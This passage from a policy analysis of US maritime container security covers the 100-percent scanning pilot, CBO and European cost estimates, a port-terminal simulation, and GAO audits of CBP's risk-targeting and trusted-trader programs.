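Weather caused problems with the machines at all three small ports. When the pilot became fully operational in October 2007, DHS reported that truck queues hadn't formed, but that heat of up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit had caused problems at Qasim and heavy rain had temporarily disabled scanners at Puerto Cortes, according to FreightWaves' *Senate panel gives DHS decent marks for maritime security*. Rain also destroyed a piece of radiation equipment at Southampton, and the port scanned less for two weeks while it waited for a replacement. Spare machines or better housings would presumably solve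 many of these problems, but under a rule that forbids unscanned containers to sail, a broken scanner stops exports.

Poor images are a more worrying failure, because a container counts as scanned even if no one can read the image. Trucks have to pass this type of imager at a suitable speed, and at Hong Kong, GAO's auditors watched them go through too fast to produce an image clear enough to verify the contents. CBP officers at Long Beach, California, showed the auditors similar images from other pilot ports, and one in which a third of the container was missing. If CBP's targeting marked such a container as risky, officers would have to image it again on arrival, too late to keep a bomb out of an American port. GAO didn't report how many images were bad, so the share of containers that officers could assess was lower than the rates in the table by an unknown amount.

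CBP also depended on the host country's customs officers to act on suspicious images. British customs assigned 12 officers to the pilot and withdrew them in April 2008, at the end of the agreed six months, because the work was keeping them from domestic duties such as detecting drugs. CBP's officers continued with only the terminal operator, and told GAO that it had become harder to get British officers to search suspicious containers. This had been easier under the earlier arrangement, in which the two services worked side by side on selected containers. Scanning more containers had left CBP less able to follow up on the suspicious ones, though GAO thought a permanent program might not have the same effect.

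British privacy law stopped customs officials from giving CBP information about a container unless that container posed a specific risk, which defeats the purpose of scanning every container. For the pilot, the two services agreed that CBP could use its own handheld radiation detectors. The European Commission told GAO that a permanent system would need a new agreement between the United States and the European Union.

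Sending the data could also be expensive. Before the pilot, CBP's link from Salalah cost about ten times as much each year as its links from the other ports. CBP expected to pay another $1.5 million a year to send the scans, but then found that the port shipped so few containers that the two programs could share a line. A busier port might have needed separate lines.

### What it cost and how it ended

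By June 2009 the US government had spent about $97 million on the pilot, $53 million of it from DHS and $43 million from the Department of Energy. GAO's figures assign $67 million of this to particular ports and leave $30 million unassigned. Salalah was the most expensive port. Together, Salalah and Singapore cost almost $22 million, but neither port scanned anything under the program.

The figure that Ahern gave Congress in the spring of 2008, about $30 million for each of the three small ports, looks too high. GAO's table puts all three together at $27 million. Even if every dollar of the unassigned costs belonged to them, the total would be $57 million, or $19 million each. That is close to the $60 million that CBP itself reported for the three ports a few months later. (The forecasts for scanning worldwide, which CBP based partly on its costs in the pilot, belong to the next section.)

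The US figures leave out what others contributed. One Hong Kong terminal operator spent about $260,000 on a control room and computer systems, and the city's customs service assigned 18 officers. Puerto Cortes had the most durable arrangement. Defense Daily reported that the port owned the scanners and charged fees for their use. This may help explain why it cost the United States less than any other port that reached full operation. Honduran officials, who were getting help fighting drug smuggling, told GAO that they wanted to continue.

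CBP stopped full scanning at Puerto Cortes. GAO testified that by February 2012, Qasim was the only port still operating under the pilot's rules, and CBP had gone back to choosing containers by risk at the others. In its budget request for fiscal year 2011, CBP had called the program a "helpful but not essential part" of its security strategy.

### What failed and what nobody tried

In June 2008, early in the trials, CBP told the Senate that it would scan every container only on selected trade routes where the risk was highest, FreightWaves reported. It then had little more than half a year of results from three small ports, Hong Kong had been scanning for five months, and Busan hadn't begun. CBP thought that full scanning needed low cargo volumes, little transshipment, a helpful host government and US funding for most of the cost, and it didn't expect to find those conditions at every port.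 In 2009, GAO looked at a longer run of the same trial and concluded that the feasibility of full scanning was still "largely unproven", a conclusion it repeated in 2012.

CBP had the better case on transshipment. Nobody in the trial found a way to image large numbers of transshipped containers without hauling them to a fixed machine, and at a port like Salalah that would have meant hauling nearly all of them. With the equipment of 2009, a rule with no exception for transshipment could have been met only if exporters shipped by other routes or ports rebuilt their yards.

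For containers that arrive by truck at a large port, GAO's more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better. No large port tried compulsory imaging at even one whole terminal, so the trial didn't measure the queues it would have caused. Some people in the business thought compulsory imaging could be done. In January 2009, four of the biggest terminal companies (APM Terminals, PSA International, Hutchison Port Holdings and Dubai Ports World) formed a group that offered to buy and run scanners for truck traffic where governments didn't want to, and to recover the cost through fees. Their representative told GAO they could have equipment in their terminals in about 18 months. The offer excluded transshipment and relied on the US government for people to read the images.

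CBP rejected the plan, arguing that terminal operators couldn't be trusted to review the scanners' results carefully because they make money by moving containers quickly. It also objected that the plan included ports outside its chosen trade routes. The first objection is reasonable, but it concerns who should run the scanners, not whether a large terminal could use them.

Ahern's argument about staffing is also weaker than it first appears. He told senators that people had to read every image because no software could, and FreightWaves puts the time at three to five minutes per image. For 11.5 million containers a year, that is 575,000 to 960,000 hours of work, or roughly 320 to 530 full-time officers if each spends 1,800 hours a year on images. Supervisors, night shifts and follow-up work would add to the total. CBP would have struggled to fill these jobs, since it had recently attracted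 only 9 qualified applicants for 40 permanent posts at foreign ports, according to GAO. Still, for a large agency, hiring several hundred image readers is a smaller obstacle than a yard full of containers that no imager can reach.

The trial was also voluntary, so its low participation is poor evidence of how ports would behave under the law itself. Hong Kong and Singapore lost nothing by saying no to a pilot, but under section 982, a port that refused to scan would lose its direct trade with the United States. CBO had assumed in 2007 that foreign ports would pay for scanners to avoid that. Governments might have complied, or they might have retaliated by demanding scans of American exports, as some had suggested they would.

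The scanning rates also did not measure security. GAO had warned in 2008 that CBP had trouble defining a measure of whether its container programs made the country safer, and that the pilot would have the same problem. Its reports on the trial give the percentage of containers scanned, but no false alarm rate and no estimate of how often an officer reviewing the results would have noticed a hidden bomb. Qasim's 86 percent was the best scanning rate any port achieved, but the chance of catching a weapon there could have been far lower.

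## What scanning everything would cost and how much it would delay

No large port has run full scanning, so every figure for its cost and delay is an estimate. The most complete set of estimates comes from CBO, which in 2016 priced two ways of meeting the mandate abroad and three ways of imaging more containers once they reach the United States. CBP would spend about $1.3 billion over ten years to keep imaging about 5 percent of arriving containers. CBO gave the foreign options as total costs and the domestic ones as increases over that $1.3 billion, so the table shows all five as totals.

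| Policy | Share of containers imaged | CBO's ten-year figure | Total | Multiple of current cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | About 5% | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 1 |
| Option 1: 453 foreign ports | 100% | $22–32 billion | $22–32 billion | 17–25 |
| Option 2: 121 foreign ports | 100%, after rerouting 3% | $12–22 billion | $12–22 billion | 9–17 |
| Option 3: US ports | About 10% | $1–2 billion more | $2.3–3.3 billion | 1.8–2.5 |
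| Option 4: all 74 US container ports | 100% | $4–8 billion more | $5.3–9.3 billion | 4–7 |
| Option 5: the 32 busiest US ports | 99.7% | $4–7 billion more | $5.3–8.3 billion | 4–6 |

CBO's estimates are in 2015 dollars and assume that traffic grows by 2.5 percent a year. Its high estimate for scanning abroad assumes today's equipment and procedures. Its low estimate assumes that CBP images containers faster, through better procedures or technology that it could deploy within several years.

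### Why scanning abroad costs so much more

Scanning every container abroad would multiply coverage by 20 and total cost by 17 to 25, so the cost per container would fall little or not at all. CBO estimated that this approach (its Option 1) would cost $150 to $220 per container, which implies about 146 million containers over the decade. Based on that count, CBP now spends about $180 on each container it images. Imaging every container at US ports would lower the average to between $36 and $64.

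Much of the difference comes from the number of sites and how busy each would be. With 12 million containers a year, the average US port in Option 4 would image about 440 a day. The 332 foreign ports in Option 1 but not in Option 2 together ship only 3 percent of the containers, or about three a day each. U.S. Customs and Border Protection required the fixed drive-through imagers it bought for its pilot to handle at least 75 containers an hour. Such a machine could image a day's containers at one of these small ports in under three minutes, but someone would still have to buy, house, maintain and staff it.

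CBO's figures give a rough price for such a site. Leaving out the 332 ports saves about $10 billion, or $30 million per port over ten years. Leaving out the 42 least busy US ports saves up to $1 billion, or $24 million each, though that figure is imprecise because CBO rounded its estimates. Option 1 has 379 more sites than Option 4. At $30 million each, they would account for about $11 billion of the $17–23 billion difference in cost between the options. The rest probably includes the cost of radiation portals, which US ports already have and many foreign ports would need.

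Under Option 2, shippers would send about 4.4 million containers over the decade through busier ports, saving roughly $2,300 per container by avoiding the cost of scanning at the smallest ports. Rerouting would be cheaper than putting scanners at every port unless the detour cost more than that, but the small ports would lose their direct trade with the United States.

The extra $17–23 billion would also provide a chance to find a bomb before it reaches an American port, which scanning at home can't. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, the top of the range GAO cites, the extra money would pay for itself if it lowered the annual probability of an attack by about 0.2 percentage points. At the bottom of the range, $58 billion, it would have to lower the probability by 3 to 4 points, which is implausible for an attack that officials considered remote. In 2009 DHS suggested that CBO do the cost-benefit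 analysis GAO wanted, but CBO estimated only the costs and wrote that the effect of any of its options on nuclear smuggling "is not clear".

An earlier DHS estimate was lower. In 2012, Napolitano told Congress that scanning at nearly 700 foreign ports would cost $16 billion, or about $23 million per port, according to a press report quoted on the blog emptywheel. Senator Coburn later described the same sum as the price of equipment. If he was right, the estimate leaves out the years of operating costs that CBO included, which would help explain why CBO's total is higher even though it covers fewer ports.

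### How many lanes a large port would need

In CBP's pilot, a container took three to five minutes to pass through the scanning system. Hong Kong shipped 894,080 containers to the United States in fiscal year 2008. Scanning all of them would have required about five lanes running day and night all year at three minutes each, or between eight and nine lanes at five minutes each. The port had nine terminals, so on average one lane at each would have been enough.

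Even this overstates the time the machines need, because the three to five minutes included an officer's examination of the image. At CBP's minimum of 75 containers an hour, two lanes could handle all of Hong Kong's US-bound traffic with capacity to spare. In 2016, Passport Systems was building a scanner at the Port of Boston. FreightWaves reported that its scan took 30 to 40 seconds, but that it could process only about 20 containers an hour because the driver had to get out of the truck before each scan and back in afterwards. The company expected automated vehicles to make the process four or five times faster.

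Buying more imaging machines or running more shifts would also increase the number of containers that can be scanned. Todd Owen of CBP told Congress in 2016 that the ten imagers at Los Angeles and Long Beach couldn't inspect thousands of containers a day. At 20 containers an hour each, they could image 1,600 in an eight-hour shift or 4,800 around the clock.

Terminal managers worry mostly about uneven truck arrivals, however, which a yearly average leaves out. *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, 2011) used records from two of the world's largest terminals and found that arrivals could vary as much as fivefold from one hour to the next. To avoid queues altogether, a terminal would need about twice the capacity that its average traffic requires.

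Space is another constraint. CBP noted that an imager needs a safety zone around it and has to stand far enough from the radiation portals to avoid interfering with them. Trucks need room to queue, and inspectors need somewhere to take suspicious containers. Many governments also prohibit drive-through imaging for health reasons, so every driver at their ports would have to get out. About half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers were transshipped, so they would never pass through a scanning lane at the gate.

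The three small pilot ports had few of these difficulties. CBP reported that the expected bottlenecks didn't appear and that scanning didn't make any container miss its ship. Containers at those ports usually waited for days before loading, so a check lasting a few minutes, or even a few hours, could fit into that wait. At Singapore, where containers leave much sooner, the same check would be more likely to cause a delay.

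### How false alarms multiply

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless containers. Scanning 12 million containers a year would produce 120,000 false alarms, or about 330 a day. If CBP scanned only the 5 percent that look risky, it would get 6,000 a year. If one container that year held a bomb and the scanner was certain to flag it, officers under full scanning would have to resolve 120,000 false alarms along with the real one. Almost no officer would see a real alarm in their career.

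The delay depends on what happens after an alarm. In the pilot, a check with a handheld radiation detector added five to ten minutes. If officers cleared all 120,000 alarms that way, it would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours a year, which is easily manageable when spread over the world's ports. But a handheld detector can't show what is inside a dense patch on an image, and unpacking a container takes far longer. A system that scans every container therefore needs a second test that is quick, clears most of the false alarms and rarely clears a real bomb.

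### A simulation of two large terminals

Bakshi and colleagues used records of real traffic to test both approaches, examining a few containers slowly and scanning all of them quickly. The records cover more than 900,000 container movements in one month of autumn 2006, including when each container entered and left the terminal. About 13 percent of the traffic at Terminal A and about 31 percent at Terminal B was bound for the United States. The researchers simulated inspections using these records and counted a container as delayed if its inspection ended after the time when it had actually been loaded.

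They first simulated the Container Security Initiative, CBP's existing program for risky containers. An inspection can't begin until 24 hours before loading, when CBP receives the shipping information. A crane then has to dig the container out of the stack, and a truck takes it to an inspection station, where the examination lasts 20 minutes on average. With one station, Terminal A could examine 4 percent of its US-bound containers with almost no delays. At 5 percent, about one in six of the selected containers missed its ship, and at 7 percent almost all of them did. Terminal B, which had more US-bound traffic, reached its limit at about 1.5 percent. Examining every US-bound container this way would take about 20 times as much inspection capacity at Terminal A and 67 times at Terminal B, and would cost around $100 per container.

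The alternative was a faster system that would scan every container as it arrived, whatever its destination. Trucks would drive through a radiation portal and a medium-energy X-ray imager in 25 seconds. The researchers assumed that the portal would flag 5 percent of containers and the imager 1 percent, independently, so 5.95 percent would trigger at least one alarm. Those containers would go through a slower pair of machines, which would take about 90 seconds. A high-energy imager would be available for any that were still suspicious.

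With four lanes at the gate of Terminal A and five on the quay, where ships unload, an average of 0.6 trucks queued at the gate and 0.1 on the quay. The gate queue peaked at 145 trucks during the month, but for 99 percent of the time it was no longer than 15. With three gate lanes, the 99 percent figure was 161 trucks, so the fourth lane's $4.25 million of equipment removed most of the queue. One second-stage station was enough for all the alarms. About 2,500 containers missed their departure, but these had spent less than six hours at the terminal, and none of them was going to the United States. The whole system cost just under $3 per container at Terminal A and about $2.50 at Terminal B.

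These costs are far lower than CBO's. Even if the cost of scanning every container were charged only to US-bound ones, it would come to about $23 each at Terminal A and $8 at Terminal B, whereas CBO's lowest figure for scanning abroad is $80. One reason is that each terminal would spread its equipment costs over nearly five million containers a year, far more than most of CBO's 453 ports handle.

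The other reason is that Bakshi and colleagues assumed software would read the images, and budgeted for only four people to run the nine first-stage lanes. If officers spent three to five minutes on every image, as in the pilot, a terminal with 400,000 arrivals a month would need about 130 to 220 full-time readers. Reading only the US-bound images would take 17 to 29 people at Terminal A and 41 to 69 at Terminal B. The researchers acknowledged that automatic alarms were still in pilot testing, and Owen had not seen a working one by 2016. Their result is therefore better evidence about the lanes than about staffing.

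The quay lanes are also more speculative than the gate lanes, because no port had tried them with large numbers of containers. They could address the problem of transshipment, since a truck already carries each unloaded container from the ship to the stack and could drive through a scanner on the way. The simulation assumed that inspections wouldn't slow the terminal's own cranes and trucks, and it left out the cost of land. Its inspection times and alarm rates came from one consultant, Charles Massey, who had managed border security work at Sandia National Laboratories.

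The alarm rates matter because the system relies on a single second-stage station. Bakshi and colleagues thought their rates were cautious, citing a report from Southampton that the number of its containers physically inspected in US ports fell from 1,000 to 7 between comparable periods of nearly five months. This is weak evidence that Southampton had few false alarms, because the number would also fall if CBP chose not to re-examine containers it had already scanned.

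The researchers also couldn't say how many bombs either system would miss, because those rates are classified. They argued that the faster system should be at least as good as the existing one, since it has better radiation detectors and keeps a high-energy imager in reserve. But the high-energy imager is used only on containers that an earlier machine has flagged, and a medium-energy imager might fail to flag a container that the high-energy one would. The simulation is good evidence that a large terminal could scan everything without long queues, but it can't show that the scanning would be worth doing.

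### Europe's much larger estimate

The European Commission's *Secure trade and 100% scanning of containers* (2010) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It drew on three outside studies, one each on customs, shipping and trade, which the Commission published that February, according to Agence Europe's *Three studies confirm negative impact of scanning all freight containers* (2010). For the customs study, researchers visited ports, collected prices from equipment makers and scaled up the results to every European port with US-bound traffic. The shipping study modelled typical journeys by road, rail and barge.

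The Commission estimated that by 2020 European ports would have to invest €430 million, hire about 2,220 extra staff and spend €225 million a year on operating costs. A large North Sea port would have to spend €51.5 million on scanning equipment, buildings and space, and a small port with little transshipment about €5 million. Staff would need about a year of experience to become proficient at reading the images. Moving containers to and from the scanners would add another €243 million to €440 million a year at 2007 volumes, or roughly 10 percent of the direct cost of transport.

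The study supports CBO's finding about small ports. In its assessment, a port shipping fewer than 50,000 containers a year to the United States would often be unable to justify the equipment and might lose that trade. The study also shows that a barge or transshipped container would need eight extra moves to reach a fixed imager. Shippers might avoid this handling by switching from rail and barge to trucks, which would increase road traffic.

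These direct costs come to between €0.4 billion and €0.7 billion a year. The Commission estimated the harm to trade at about €10 billion for the EU and the United States combined and €17 billion for the world. The €10 billion comes from an economic model in which higher transport costs raise prices and reduce trade. The worldwide figure comes from what the Commission called "further rough calculations". Some indirect loss is plausible, but a loss 15 to 24 times the direct cost needs more explanation than the Commission gave.

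Delay might account for part of it. The Commission thought containers could spend two or three extra days at terminals, although the scan itself would take minutes. But it estimated that the capital tied up in goods by each day's delay would cost only €6.6 million a year. Three days would cost about €20 million, a small fraction of €10 billion. The Commission warned that this could seriously understate the damage when a factory is waiting for parts. The US National Association of Manufacturers put the cost of each day's delay at $5.67 billion a year, a figure Bakshi and colleagues cite from a dispute over CBP's paperwork rules. That figure covers a much larger share of US trade, but the difference is several hundredfold, so the manufacturers must have counted a great deal besides interest on the goods.

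The Commission was also a party to the dispute and described the EU as "resolutely opposed" to full scanning, so it had an interest in a high estimate. Its estimates of staff and equipment are specific enough to check and look reasonable, but its estimates of trade losses are too weakly supported to rely on much.

An earlier Commission estimate shows how much the cost per container can depend on which containers are counted. PortNews' *EU slams 100pc box scanning as too costly to implement* reports on a leaked memo that put the cost at Southampton at more than $500 per container. The Commission divided the total cost of a six-month trial by the number of US-bound containers scanned. The trial checked 90,000 containers for radiation at the gate, but the port shipped only about 20,000 a year to the United States. The estimate made scanning look expensive because it spread the cost of equipment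 that lasts for years over a few months of light use.

### If other countries demanded the same

CBO warned that other governments might require the United States to scan its exports in return. That could add $15–31 billion to either option, raising the ten-year total to $37–63 billion for Option 1 and $27–53 billion for Option 2. The addition is roughly as much as the original plan would cost, and about three times what the US would spend on imaging all its imports at home. Exports would cost more than imports probably because CBP doesn't routinely scan exports and would have to set up most of the system from scratch, including the radiation checks.

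Owen told Congress that scanning every outbound container would slow American ports because people still had to do so much of the work. In the Commission's model, the worldwide loss of €17 billion would almost double if Europe demanded the same treatment, and could approach €150 billion a year if every country adopted the rule. The €150 billion estimate has all the weaknesses of the €17 billion one.

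It is harder to judge how likely the demands were. FreightWaves' *EU offers harsh indictment of box scan law* quotes a European view that it was difficult to imagine scanning "in one direction, to U.S.-bound containers only". Such threats are easy to make before a law takes effect, and a government that thinks full scanning is useless would be paying for something it doesn't want if it followed through. Even so, a government that had just forced its own ports to scan for America's benefit would be under pressure to get something in return.

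Bakshi and colleagues thought reciprocal demands from other countries might be manageable. Their system scans every container regardless of destination, so a terminal using it would already meet any other country's scanning requirement. American terminals would have to install it too, but at a few dollars per container, the cost would be much lower than CBO's estimate. This again depends on software that can read the images.

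### Who would pay

The 2007 law did not specify who would pay for the scanning, so each party could plan on someone else paying. CBO considered having the US government pay, which would require raising CBP's budget by 17 to 25 percent under Option 1, or having it charge shippers fees to recover the cost. Defense Daily reported that the Bush and Obama administrations both resisted the mandate partly because the United States would probably have to pay a large share of the cost.

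In Europe, neither customs authorities nor terminal operators were ready to cover the extra costs, though port authorities and operators told the Commission's researchers that they would handle the additional container movements if they could charge for them. FreightWaves reported that many people expected terminals and shipping lines to pay at first, then pass the cost on to customers who wanted access to the American market. American importers and shoppers would then pay much of the cost, even if the US government spent nothing.

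Bakshi and colleagues hoped that terminal operators would willingly pay for scanning as a form of insurance. If a bomb went off in a container, governments would probably demand that ports start scanning everything immediately, and a terminal without scanners might have to stop work. Images of containers that had already left could also help investigators find where the bomb entered the supply chain, so trade elsewhere could resume. But an operator that buys scanners bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other ports and the public, so many operators would prefer to wait for someone else to act.

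The pilot also had no consistent rule for who paid. The US government bought most of the equipment, Pakistan paid for the inspection site at Qasim, and terminal operators covered fuel, electricity and their drivers' time. Scanning could continue only while each party was willing to keep paying, which is why Southampton's rail containers went unscanned after April 2008.

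## How risk targeting works and what audits found

Scanning everything abroad would cost many times what CBP spends on imaging now, so the case for the current system depends on how well CBP picks the few containers it images. CBO put the share imaged at 5 percent for 2016 and Chirls put it at 3 to 5 percent for 2026, which suggests that it has changed little in ten years. CBP chooses containers mostly from paperwork, and starts before they are on a ship.

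### From the manifest to the exit gate

CBP's first information about a shipment comes from the shipping line. GAO explained in 2012 that, under the 24-hour rule, the line must send CBP its cargo manifest 24 hours before loading US-bound cargo at the foreign port.

In 2009 CBP added the "10+2" rule, formally the Importer Security Filing and Additional Carrier Requirements. Importers supply ten more pieces of information, such as the country of origin, and carriers supply two, including each container's position on the ship. CBP can compare these positions with the manifest to find containers that nobody declared. GAO noted in 2010 that containers are inherently high risk if their contents aren't on the manifest. Some of the 10+2 data must reach CBP before loading, and the rest before the ship arrives.

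CBP feeds all this into the Automated Targeting System (ATS), a computer model that applies weighted rules to the data and gives each shipment a risk score for a particular threat. In the simplest model of this kind, every rule that matches a shipment adds its weight to the total. In an invented example, a first-time importer adds 20 points, a route that makes no commercial sense adds 30, and a weight that doesn't fit the declared goods adds 25. If the threshold for "high risk" is 70, only a shipment that matches all three rules exceeds it. The threshold has to reflect how many examinations a port can handle as well as how much risk CBP will accept.

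CBP officers called targeters then review the score and the documents. They use the score to help decide how closely to review a shipment or whether to image it. But they generally have to hold shipments rated high risk for examination unless they can justify a waiver.

If the container is still abroad, CBP may ask the host country to examine it under the Container Security Initiative, which began in January 2002, according to GAO's *Container Security* (2005). If the host doesn't, CBP can order the carrier not to load the container, or it can examine the container on arrival. An undated summary of CBP results by CSCB, the Canadian customs brokers' association, lists 49,415 examinations under the initiative and 10.8 million bills of lading (the carriers' receipts for shipments) that officers reviewed, or roughly one examination for every 220 bills.

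Host countries also limit what CBP's officers can see and look for. GAO reported in 2013 that one country's law prevents its customs agency from sending scanned images to anyone else, so CBP needs officers at each port to view them. At some ports CBP has tried to look for contraband other than weapons of mass destruction, but it needs the host government's approval.

While the ship is at sea, importers and carriers send updates and CBP runs the data through ATS again. On arrival, officers image any high-risk container that nobody scanned abroad. Every container, whatever its score, then passes through a radiation portal before it leaves the port. This is the only check in the sequence that doesn't depend on documents.

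### What trusted traders give and get

Some companies get less scrutiny because CBP has checked them in advance. They belong to the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary program that Congress wrote into law in 2006. Importers, carriers, customs brokers, port operators and some foreign manufacturers can apply. Small businesses make up about 70 percent of the members, according to CBP's *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026), a Federal Register notice about possible new rules.

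An applicant has to show that it meets CBP's minimum security criteria. CBP reviews the company's plans for securing its supply chain and confirms that it meets the criteria through a joint review called validation. In return, members get shorter waits at the border and fewer examinations, according to a summary of the notice in National Law Review. Members in higher tiers get more benefits. CSCB reported that members in Tiers 2 and 3 had become exempt from one type of compliance examination, and that CBP was working to exempt them from imaging examinations too.

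Exempting trusted companies lets CBP examine more of everyone else's cargo. If CTPAT members ship half of the 12 million containers that arrive each year and CBP can image 600,000, it could image 5 percent of each half. Imaging only 1 percent of the members' containers would let it image 9 percent of the rest. This makes the country safer only if members' containers are less likely to hold a weapon. CTPAT's criteria give some reason to expect that, but they concern a company's security practices, and CBP exempts containers that its officers haven't looked inside.

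### Rules that nobody tested regularly

Auditors have been asking for evidence that the targeting works since soon after it began. In December 2003, GAO found that CBP's targeting system, ATS, lacked several recognized modelling practices, and that CBP hadn't done the full assessments of threats and weak points that experts considered necessary. In 2006 testimony quoted by Domestic Preparedness, GAO said CBP still had no key controls to give reasonable assurance that ATS picked out the containers most likely to hold a smuggled weapon of mass destruction.

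CBP was also slow to use the information it collected. The 10+2 filings began in 2009, and CBP's preliminary analysis suggested that they could reveal risks earlier in a container's journey. But in September 2010 GAO found that CBP hadn't finished adding the new data to its criteria for national security threats and had no timetable for doing so. CBP updated the criteria in January 2011, about two years after importers began sending the extra data.

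In 2012 GAO examined the rules CBP uses for these threats, which CBP calls the maritime national security weight set because each rule carries a weight. GAO's auditors visited six CBP units and concluded that the agency needed to assess the system regularly. They made two recommendations about how to do it, and DHS accepted them. Regular testing matters because trade changes, and without it CBP would have no way to tell that a rule was out of date. For example, a route that was unusual in 2005 may be ordinary by 2012, and a rule that still penalizes it will send inspectors to harmless containers.

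The choice of foreign ports had a similar weakness. FEDweek reported that, according to GAO's 2013 audit, CBP hadn't regularly assessed which ports posed the greatest cargo risk, although the Coast Guard, another DHS agency, updated its own assessment of foreign port risks every year. Officers under the Container Security Initiative could therefore be working at the ports that had mattered most when the program began, even if others had since become riskier.

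### How many high-risk shipments went unexamined

In January 2015 GAO reported on what happened after the computer flagged a shipment. From fiscal year 2009 to 2013, CBP rated less than 1 percent of arriving maritime shipments as high risk. That is well below CBO's 5 percent, but the two figures probably measure different things. A shipment can fill several containers, and CBP may also image containers for other reasons, such as to look for drugs.

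GAO couldn't establish how many of the high-risk shipments went unexamined, because CBP had no accurate data on what had happened to them. GAO's testimony the following year, *Maritime Security* (2016), said that CBP's data overstated the number of high-risk shipments. This error could make CBP look worse than it was, because unexamined shipments that were wrongly recorded as high-risk would look like dangerous shipments that officers had let through.

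The waivers made the records harder to interpret. An officer can release a high-risk shipment without an examination if it falls under a "standard exception", or if the officer has an "articulable reason" to think it isn't high risk after all. The Washington Examiner's *Border patrol doesn’t screen all high-risk shipments* gives a data error as an example of an articulable reason. That sort of waiver is sensible because, for instance, a name on a shipping document may match a suspect's, and ten minutes of research may show that they are different people.

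The standard exceptions were the larger problem. According to HSToday, GAO found that CBP had no agency-wide definitions of them, so officers might have been waiving examinations they should have carried out. Two ports could treat the same kind of shipment differently, and their decisions would be counted together in the national statistics.

The department's inspector general reported more reassuring results that year from the Houston seaport, which generally followed CBP's policy on high-risk cargo (DHS OIG, 2015). But officers there documented waivers and exceptions poorly, and the computer system needed tighter control over who could authorize a waiver in the port director's name. The national statistics on waivers come from the same records, so recording errors at a port also mislead its supervisors in Washington.

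Ten years later, when CBP had been targeting containers for more than two decades, GAO was still asking for a measure of success. For its January 2025 report, *Maritime Cargo Security*, GAO interviewed Coast Guard and CBP officials from 16 field locations at eight seaports, which it chose for variety rather than as a representative sample. It recommended that the Coast Guard and its partners set measurable performance goals for the layered approach and use them to judge whether it was effective. DHS agreed with the recommendation.

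These audits found that the government couldn't show how well targeting worked, and better record-keeping would fix only part of that problem. None of them found that targeting had let a weapon through.

### No bombs to count

No one has ever found a nuclear weapon in a shipping container, so the two measures that would normally be enough to judge a targeting system don't work here. The share of flagged containers that hold a weapon is zero however good the rules are, and the share of all smuggled weapons that the system flags can't be calculated.

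A long run of clean examinations provides a little information. At 600,000 images a year, CBP would examine six million containers in ten years. If the images would have revealed any bomb and none appeared, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in two million containers of the kind CBP picks hold a bomb. But the calculation doesn't cover the other 95 percent of containers, and a smuggler who understood the system would try to use one of those.

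Drug seizures are the obvious substitute for nuclear seizures as a test of targeting, because there are enough of them to count, but they may not show whether the system would catch a nuclear weapon. A system that regularly finds cocaine must be using some real information. But drug smugglers ship repeatedly, and officers learn about routes, companies and methods from every seizure. Someone smuggling a nuclear weapon might do it once, with no earlier shipments to learn from. ATS also scores particular threats separately, so success against drugs might not be good evidence that its rules for weapons work.

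Seizures are also an imperfect measure of drug enforcement itself, because they include only what officers found. If seizures double, CBP's targeting may have improved, or smugglers may have sent twice as much.

### What random examinations would add

CBP could deal with the second weakness by examining some containers at random, which would let it estimate the share of drug shipments it catches, as seizure figures alone cannot. Suppose it images 600,000 targeted containers in a year and finds drugs in 3,000, or one in 200. Suppose it also picks 10,000 at random from the other 11.4 million and finds drugs in 10, or one in 1,000. Targeted containers are then five times as likely as the others to hold drugs. But at a rate of one in 1,000, about 11,400 of the others also hold drugs, so targeting caught 3,000 out of about 14,400 shipments, or 21 percent.

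An estimate based on only ten finds would be rough. The true number of missed loads could easily be between about 5,500 and 21,000, which would mean CBP caught between 12 and 35 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range. Random examinations would also uncover smuggling methods that no rule describes yet, and officers could then write rules for them.

Random sampling gives almost no baseline for a threat as rare as a single bomb. If CBP examined 10,000 containers chosen at random from 12 million and found them all clean, thousands of the rest could still contain something illicit. Random examinations can test how well targeting recognizes ordinary smuggling and false paperwork, but people still have to guess how well it would recognize a weapon.

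It is unclear whether CBP runs such examinations on sea containers. The best sign that it has done so is CSCB's mention of "stratified compliance exams". A stratified sample is drawn at random from each group in a population, so the name suggests a random check, but CSCB doesn't explain how CBP chose the containers. Searches of public documents found no published results from these examinations and no random program aimed at weapons.

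If the examinations were random, exempting CTPAT's upper tiers from them was a mistake. CBP examines these companies less because it believes they are safer, and randomly sampling their containers would be the most direct way to check that belief. CBP could have examined a few hundred of these containers a year with little disruption to the companies. Without them, the sample measures only how honest the less trusted traders are, and CBP has to assume the trusted ones are honest.

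CBP does see value in checking paperwork at random. In its September 2026 notice, it asks whether it should demand foreign export documents from importers at random, partly "to assess the extent of non-compliance with other U.S. law". For goods that pose a grave risk to national security, it also asks whether to demand the documents at random or for every import.

### When the shipper is trusted

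An adversary who knows how the system works has good reason to use a trusted shipper, whose containers should get low scores and few examinations. Help from a packer at the factory or a driver on the way to the port might be enough, so the adversary may not need to own the company or bribe its managers.

Seals offer only limited protection against this. CBP recognized in a study that someone could bypass a container's seal by removing the door, and concluded that it needed a device to record intrusions through any of the six sides. DHS started four projects to develop technology for detecting intrusions and tracking containers. By early 2012 it had completed operational tests at sea for two of the projects, covering only one possible use of the technology. Some companies didn't want to buy the devices because they already had to comply with so many container security programs. CBP would also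 have needed permission to install readers at ports, and an agreement on who would respond to alarms.

CBP answers that no layer has to work alone. If a bad shipment gets past the trusted-trader program, its 10+2 data might look odd, an officer might notice it, or the radiation portal might detect it. This is a good answer when the layers fail for different reasons. If three checks each caught half of all bombs and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in eight.

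The layers in the container system are less independent than that. The manifest, the importer's filing, the ATS score and the officer's review all depend heavily on what the shipping documents contain and who the companies are. If a trusted company honestly declares a load of machine parts, but one of its packers has hidden a bomb among them, all four checks would probably pass the container because they rely on an honest declaration from a reliable source. The only routine test left would be the radiation portal at the exit, which is too late to protect the port. An intelligence tip could still expose the bomb, but ports can't count on getting one.

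The official reply is more convincing for less capable adversaries. A group without a contact inside a trusted company would have to set up its own importer, whose short history might raise its risk score, or spend years building a good record. Recruiting an insider also adds another person who might talk.

### The customs order of June 2026

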